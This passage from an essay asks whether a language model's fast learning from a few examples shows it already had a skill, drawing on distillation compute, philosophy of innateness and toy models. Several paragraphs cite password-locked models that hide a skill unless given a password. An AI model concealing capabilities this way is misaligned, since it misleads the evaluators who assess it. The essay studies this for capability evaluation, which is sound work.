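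But a model's potential includes both what it can already do and what it can easily learn, and these results don't distinguish between them. The extra pretraining text may also be unrelated to the skill. If a developer doubles the pretraining data by adding recipes and sports reports, the ratio for a chemistry task halves, although the model has trained on no more chemistry.

### Counting the teacher's compute

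In distillation, much of the computation happens outside the model being tested. Fine-tuning s1 took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. If the chips ran at half their peak speed, as the Commission assumes in its examples, this used about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That figure excludes the compute used to train and run the stronger model that produced the reasoning traces.

Google has not published the size of that model, so the following figures are only an illustration. They assume a student with 32 billion parameters and 18 trillion pretraining tokens, and a teacher with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion. The teacher writes 59,000 traces of 5,000 tokens each, and the developer uses 1,000 of them:

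| Compute included | FLOP | Share of the student's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the student | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.0004% |
| Also writing all 59,000 traces | 2.5 × 10²⁰ | 0.007% |
| Also training the teacher | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | about 1,000% |

The ratio varies by a factor of about three million, depending on what the evaluator decides to count.

Regulators also have to choose which compute to count. For a systemic-risk model, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, including data the developer discards. It doesn't count the compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data or to train a teacher model. For other models, it counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters, which would be the first row of the table.

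Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to take more account of the teacher, the model that a distilled model learns from. They cite one experiment in which distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, and a small model that took one-fiftieth as much compute as its teacher. They recommend that when regulators apply compute thresholds to distilled models, they assume distillation reduced the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten.

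The most useful count depends on the purpose. An attacker who can download the traces needs only the compute in the first row, so that row is the relevant one for an evaluator who wants to know who could obtain the skill. The third row is a poor measure of what the student learned, because the teacher's training compute also produced everything else the teacher can do. A thousand traces from a model that took a lot of compute to train might contain a method the student lacked, or only a way of laying out methods it already knew, and the compute would be the same in both cases.

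## Whether learning from a handful of examples shows prior possession

Bits, program lengths and compute all measure how much it took to get a skill out of a model. To conclude from a small amount that the model already had the skill, researchers need a further argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. The skill takes a lot of information to specify.
2. The training examples carried only a little.
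3. So most of the information was already in the model.
4. So the model already had the skill.

The first three steps are sometimes sound, as with the very short program that brought out Olmo 3 32B's school mathematics. The move from the third step to the fourth is the weak point, because the model may have had only a general ability to learn, or the parts from which it could build the skill. A pupil who picks up long division from two examples must already have known a lot, including subtraction and the times tables, but need not have known long division.

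Philosophers have argued about the same inference for more than two thousand years, with people in place of models.

### Socrates and the slave boy

In *Innateness*, Gross and Rey trace the earliest and most famous argument for innate ideas to Plato's *Meno*. In a scene included in *Unit 3*, a set of Oklahoma State University readings on the theory of knowledge, Socrates draws a square with two-foot sides and an area of four square feet. He asks a slave boy who has never studied geometry how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says four feet, and Socrates shows him that this gives sixteen square feet. The boy then tries three feet, which gives nine, and admits that he doesn't know.

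Socrates now puts four of the original squares together and draws a diagonal across each. The diagonals form a tilted square made of four half-squares, so its area is eight. When Socrates asks which line produces this figure, the boy points to the diagonal. Socrates says he only asked questions, and Meno, the boy's master, is certain that nobody ever taught the boy geometry. Socrates concludes that the boy was recollecting something his soul knew before he was born, though he admits he is not fully confident of everything he has said.

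The obvious objection is that leading questions teach. Khalidi (2002), in *Nature and Nurture in Cognition*, calls the exchange notorious for its hints and for introducing new concepts, and the dialogue supports this. The boy got the length wrong each time he had to propose one himself, and he found the right line only after Socrates had drawn it. Many of his replies are just "Yes". This objection applies to the second step of the argument, because the questions gave the boy far more information than Socrates admitted. An evaluator makes the same mistake when estimating how much information a set of worked solutions gives a model by counting only the final answers and not the reasoning.

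The hints don't explain everything, however. To follow the proof, the boy had to understand Greek, multiply three by three, see that four halves make two wholes, and give up a guess when it led to the wrong area. He could have had all these abilities without knowing the theorem. Even if Socrates had asked no leading questions, the scene would show only that the boy could learn geometry, not that he already knew it.

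### Triggering and learning

The modern version of the dispute began with the linguist Noam Chomsky. Cain writes in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* that children typically know the grammar of their language by the age of four, although the sentences they hear seem to fit several conflicting sets of rules. For example, turning "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question requires moving the second "is" to the front, but a child who had heard only simple questions might conclude that the first "is" always moves. Parents also rarely tell children that a sentence is ungrammatical. Chomsky concluded that children are born with some knowledge specific to language, which he called universal grammar. His reasoning is known as the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

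The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* (2012), which Cain's entry replaced, points out that the argument leaves two possibilities. Either children have innate information about language, or their general ability to learn is more powerful than earlier theories assumed. The psychologist Michael Tomasello defends the second view. In Cain's example, a child hears "toy gone" when a toy disappears and "food gone" when the plate is empty. The child works out what "gone" means and learns the pattern "X gone", which can be used with new words. This requires the ability to spot patterns and to share attention and intentions with an adult, both of which people use for much more than language.

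Cain doubts that parents reliably supply sentences of the right difficulty at the right time, as Tomasello's account seems to require. Other critics of Chomsky argue that the speech children hear is richer and cleaner than he thought. The dispute about children, like the dispute about models, is therefore about how much the examples contained and what a general learner could do with them.

One of the philosopher Stephen Stich's proposals for defining innate belief is that experience triggers the belief without supplying its content. Khalidi develops this into the view that an ability is innate to the degree that it would emerge from experience containing much less information than the ability does. Stich saw a difficulty with this idea. Someone who concludes that all swans are white after seeing a hundred white ones has a belief that goes well beyond the evidence, but nobody would call it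 innate.

Khalidi replies that both sides already accept some innate principles for generalising from experience. The debate is about what a learner contributes beyond those principles, so their contribution should be excluded. For fine-tuning, this means first subtracting what a good general learner would contribute, which requires a comparison model that learns equally well but lacks the skill. A model with random weights isn't suitable because it can't process the question as language.

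The philosopher Jerry Fodor distinguished learning a concept from having it triggered by experience. Cain's *50,000 Innate Concepts* describes triggering as "brute-causal" and learning as "rational-causal". In learning, the experience gives the learner some reason to adopt the concept rather than merely activating it. Fodor concluded that people don't learn most of their concepts.

The password on a password-locked model is a clear example of a trigger, because it brings out programming skill but contains nothing about programming. Training examples usually do contain information about the skill. Good demonstrations restored the skill of locked models more fully than mediocre ones did, so the content mattered even though the models already had the skill.

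Critics of Fodor have made a similar point about people. Sterelny, in *Fodor's nativism*, agrees that people don't generally acquire concepts by testing definitions. But he argues that the experiences behind a concept are not arbitrary and that the mind processes them, which is more than switching on an existing mechanism. Antony (2020), in *Not rational, but not brutely causal either*, proposes a third, "intelligible-causal" kind of process to explain why people usually get the concept of a doorknob from doorknobs, which would be puzzling if any stimulus could trigger it. Fine-tuning may often be a process of this third kind, and if so, showing that examples did more than trigger a skill would not show that they taught it.

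### Ten bits and two learners

Learning from a handful of examples does not prove that the learner already had the skill. Suppose a machine has ten switches and a lamp. A hidden rule picks out some of the switches, and the lamp lights when an odd number of those switches are on. Each switch is either in the rule or not, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible rules. Turning on one switch alone shows whether it is in the rule, which halves the number of possible rules. After ten such examples, one for each switch, only one rule is left. A learner can then predict the lamp for all 1,024 settings after seeing only ten.

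One learner has stored all 1,024 rules in advance, each as a complete table of 1,024 answers, which takes about a million bits. It crosses out the tables that don't match the examples until one remains. Another learner has no tables. It starts with the fact that the lamp depends on whether an odd number of the relevant switches are on, records which switches matter, and works out its answers from that record.

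Both learners start by giving each answer a probability of one half. They need the same ten examples, absorb the same ten bits and make the same predictions at every stage, so excess description length (EDL) is the same for both. Yet it seems natural to say that the first learner already had the rule and the second built it. The first had it only in a weak sense, since it also had 1,023 wrong rules and no way to tell which was right.

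Without any assumption about the rule, it takes 1,024 bits to describe what the lamp does, one for each setting. The examples supplied ten. The learner supplied the other 1,014, as in the third step, but the second learner got them from knowing that rules of this kind depend on whether a count is odd. That knowledge doesn't favour the right rule over the other 1,023.

This knowledge could come from experience. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) point out in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* that nobody can generalise from examples without some constraint on the hypotheses they consider. They suggest that some constraints are innate and that learners can acquire the rest. Someone could learn the odd-count principle from dozens of lamp machines, then work out a new machine's rule from ten examples without having met that rule before. Pretraining may give language models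 many such constraints.

Donoway and colleagues use a related toy model, called hypothesis collapse, to explain how one example can bring out a skill. A learner considers m possible rules, and a single example is consistent with only one of them. This example reduces the learner's uncertainty about the rule by log₂ m bits, even if the example's answer is only yes or no. If a pretrained model already has a few candidate skills, one example may be enough to show it which to use. But the same reasoning applies equally to rules the learner has stored and rules it could build.

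The paper also caps the amount one label can add to EDL at the smaller of log₂ m and log₂ of the number of possible labels, so a yes-or-no answer can add at most 1 bit. A learner could then seemingly settle on one of 1,024 rules, a gain of 10 bits, while EDL rises by only 1 bit.

That can't happen for a learner that weighs the rules correctly. Suppose only one of the 1,024 rules predicts "yes" for a certain setting. The learner then gives "yes" a probability of 1 in 1,024, and if the answer is "yes", its loss is ten bits, which equals the drop in its uncertainty. The cap therefore holds only on average. Such questions usually reveal little, because the answer is almost always "no", which rules out only one rule. Their expected gain is about 0.01 bits, while a question that splits the rules evenly always gives one bit. A language model might still come close to the paper's description, because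 its probabilities need not reflect the skills available to it, but showing this would take evidence about the model, which the toy example doesn't provide.

With forty switches, there are about 1.1 trillion possible rules, and forty examples are enough to identify the right one. Storing a table for every rule would take more than 10²⁴ bits, far more than any language model can hold. If a model could learn any one of these rules from forty examples, it would have to build the rule rather than retrieve a stored table. Fast learning can therefore be evidence against prior possession when a learner does equally well on every rule in a very large family.

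Bayesian models describe learning as weighing hypotheses against evidence, which is what both lamp learners do. Perfors (2012) writes that these models are neither strongly nativist nor strongly empiricist, because they can represent either view. Their advantage is that researchers who use them must specify what the learner starts with, which the four-step argument does not do.

### New things learned fast and old ones recovered slowly

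The argument does not apply to a single arbitrary fact, such as an invented person's birthday, because a handful of examples contains enough information to specify it.

One sentence of advice can completely change how well someone plays a game. In an invented game, two players take turns adding 1, 2 or 3 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. People who know only the rules will often lose to a good opponent. If someone tells them to leave the total on 1, 5, 9, 13 or 17 whenever they can, they will play perfectly. They already knew the arithmetic needed to use this advice, but not the strategy. Someone who didn't know arithmetic would need a much longer explanation. Whether a skill "takes a lot of information to specify" therefore depends on what the learner already knows.

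A long training run doesn't show that a skill was missing either. Khalidi compares innateness to fragility. If a sledgehammer crushes a glass, we can't conclude that the glass was tough, because a light tap might also have broken it. Some password-locked models needed up to four times as much data as others to recover the same skill, although all of them had it.

Khalidi suggests testing an identical glass with a smaller force. This is easier with models than with glasses or children, because anyone with the weights can make an exact copy and try a gentler method. A success would show that the skill needed less training than the first method used. But a failure would leave the question open, since an untried method might still work.

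### Reach instead of possession

Li and Liu avoid asking what a model contains. They ask instead what is within its accessible support, meaning what it can practically produce, and they describe four regimes of post-training, which run from elicitation to creation:

| Regime | Before training | What training has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | The model already produces the behaviour reliably | Make it more consistent |
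| Tail reweighting | The behaviour is rare but turns up in repeated sampling | Select successful attempts and make them common |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Ordinary attempts go wrong before they reach the end | Change how the model makes its attempts |
| Unsupported | The model gives the behaviour no probability | Bring in new information or a different way of learning |

If reinforcement learning beats supervised fine-tuning on ordinary demonstrations, the reason may be tail reweighting, with the reward selecting rare successes that the demonstrations lacked. For a fair test, Li and Liu recommend comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on successes selected in the same way.

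Barriers are harder to classify. A model might get each step of a 20-step proof right one time in ten. A complete attempt would then succeed once in 10²⁰ tries, so no realistic amount of sampling would find the proof. If a program checks each step and lets the model retry, the model needs about 200 single-step tries on average. The weights are the same in both cases, but the proof is within the model's reach only if the budget includes the checker.

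The unsupported regime has a clear mathematical boundary. Li and Liu show that supervised fine-tuning is equivalent to giving each answer y an "energy" of

E(y) = −β · log(p_demo(y) / p₀(y)),

where p_demo is the answer's probability in the demonstrations and p₀ is its probability under the base model. The formula breaks down when the demonstrations contain an answer to which the base model gives a probability of exactly zero. At that point, training can no longer amount to reweighting what the model already does. But language models almost never give a probability of exactly zero, so the boundary that matters in practice is a budget that someone has to choose.

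Li and Liu acknowledge that accessible support is not a formal object with a "unique estimator". It depends on the base model, how it is sampled, the signal used to judge its answers and the compute available. The lamp machine shows how much the amount of compute matters. Before seeing any examples, a learner that guesses at random among the 1,024 rules has a 63% chance of finding the right one at least once in 1,024 guesses, so finding it looks like elicitation. With forty switches, even a million guesses would have about a one-in-a-million chance, so finding the rule looks like creation. The learner uses the same method in both cases, and only the number of examples rises, from ten to forty.

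Li and Liu's definition also risks circularity because its budget includes optimisation. If the budget covered the training run under study, everything the run taught would count as already within reach. Researchers who use the definition should exclude that run and state how much other training they allow. They can then use it to answer a practical question about what the model could do before the run, but it still doesn't distinguish a stored rule from one that the model could build.

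### Degrees, interventions and other evidence

One response to these problems is to treat possession as a matter of degree, as Khalidi does with innateness. He describes a comparison by the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. Infants understand that objects are solid and move continuously months before they understand gravity and inertia. They have had about the same exposure to both, so Spelke conjectured that more of the first kind of understanding is innate. The comparison needs no absolute measure, because the amount of experience cancels out. The experiments on familiar and unfamiliar facts had the same design.

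Treating possession as a matter of degree is useful when a model has part of a skill, which is probably common. But a large head start can come from being good at learning in general, so even a precise measure of it doesn't show that the model already had some of the skill. Khalidi also warns that comparisons between different kinds of ability are precarious, and that information in the mathematical sense is not the same as the content of what someone knows.

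Another response is to define possession relative to a stated intervention. The philosopher Elliott Sober made a similar proposal for innateness. On his account, a trait is innate for an organism with certain genes if it appears in every environment in a chosen range, and the choice of range depends on the purpose. Gross and Rey note that this makes innateness relative. They also raise the counterexample that people would come to believe they have noses in any normal environment, but presumably they learn this.

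For models, the equivalent is a claim such as "this model scores 80% on the chemistry test after training on ten examples of this kind". Anyone can check this claim, and it is the information an evaluator worried about misuse most needs. The counterexample applies here too, since the ten examples may have taught the model whatever it lacked. This possibility doesn't matter to the evaluator, but it matters to anyone testing the superficial alignment hypothesis.

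To find out where a skill came from, researchers need evidence other than how fast it was learned. Biologists get it by controlling what an animal experiences. Khalidi cites flycatchers that sang the same songs whether they grew up alone or in the wild, and rats kept in darkness for their first three months that still avoided a visual cliff when they first saw light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes newborn chicks that spent their first day with a single object that was never hidden. When researchers hid the object behind one of two screens the next day, the chicks searched behind the correct screen.

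The equivalent for a language model is to remove the relevant text from pretraining. Researchers would pretrain two models identically, except that one model's data would contain no chemistry, then fine-tune both on the same ten examples. If both learned equally well, the speed must have come from general learning ability or from knowledge of other subjects. If only the ordinary model learned quickly, the speed depended on the chemistry text. The experiment would be expensive, and removing all the chemistry would be hard because it also appears in recipes, news stories and biology textbooks. The experiment would also leave open whether the chemistry text had supplied the skill itself or only its parts.

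Adding relevant training is easier than removing it. Donoway and colleagues taught a model a related skill before the target task, and Mao and colleagues compared versions of OLMo 2 with and without mid-training. In both cases, the same kind of model improved less easily without the extra training, so general learning ability alone can't explain the difference. But each result covers only a few tasks. In Donoway and colleagues' experiment, the earlier skill also differed from the target skill, so quick learning showed only that the model had something close to the target.

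Researchers can also look for the mechanism inside the model. Khalidi treats innateness as a disposition, like fragility, that scientists must infer from behaviour until they understand its physical basis, and he notes that they can't simply infer an animal's abilities from its genes. A model's weights are easier to inspect and change, though identifying a skill in them is also hard. Inspecting the two lamp learners would settle the question, because only one of them contains a million bits of tables.

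For good evidence that a real model already had a skill, researchers would have to find the components that produce correct answers in the base model, show that the fine-tuned model uses the same ones, and show that disabling them removes the skill while leaving other abilities largely intact. The last step matters because a model may use some components for almost everything, such as those that copy a name from earlier in the text. A skill that depended only on components like these could still be new. Niyigaba and colleagues have a partial result of this kind, because they recovered some lost accuracy by switching off attention heads, without any training. This rules out teaching, but only for a skill that the researchers had hidden themselves.

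A simpler test is to compare the real skill with an invented one of similar complexity. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on ordinary chess and another on chess with a changed rule for how the knight moves. If both copies learned equally fast, the speed would be little evidence of whether the model already knew chess. If the first copy needed ten games and the second ten thousand, prior knowledge of ordinary chess would be a likely explanation. But the model's habits from ordinary chess could also slow the second copy down. The invented skill should therefore be as unlike the real one as possible while being equally hard to learn, and such a skill may be hard to find.
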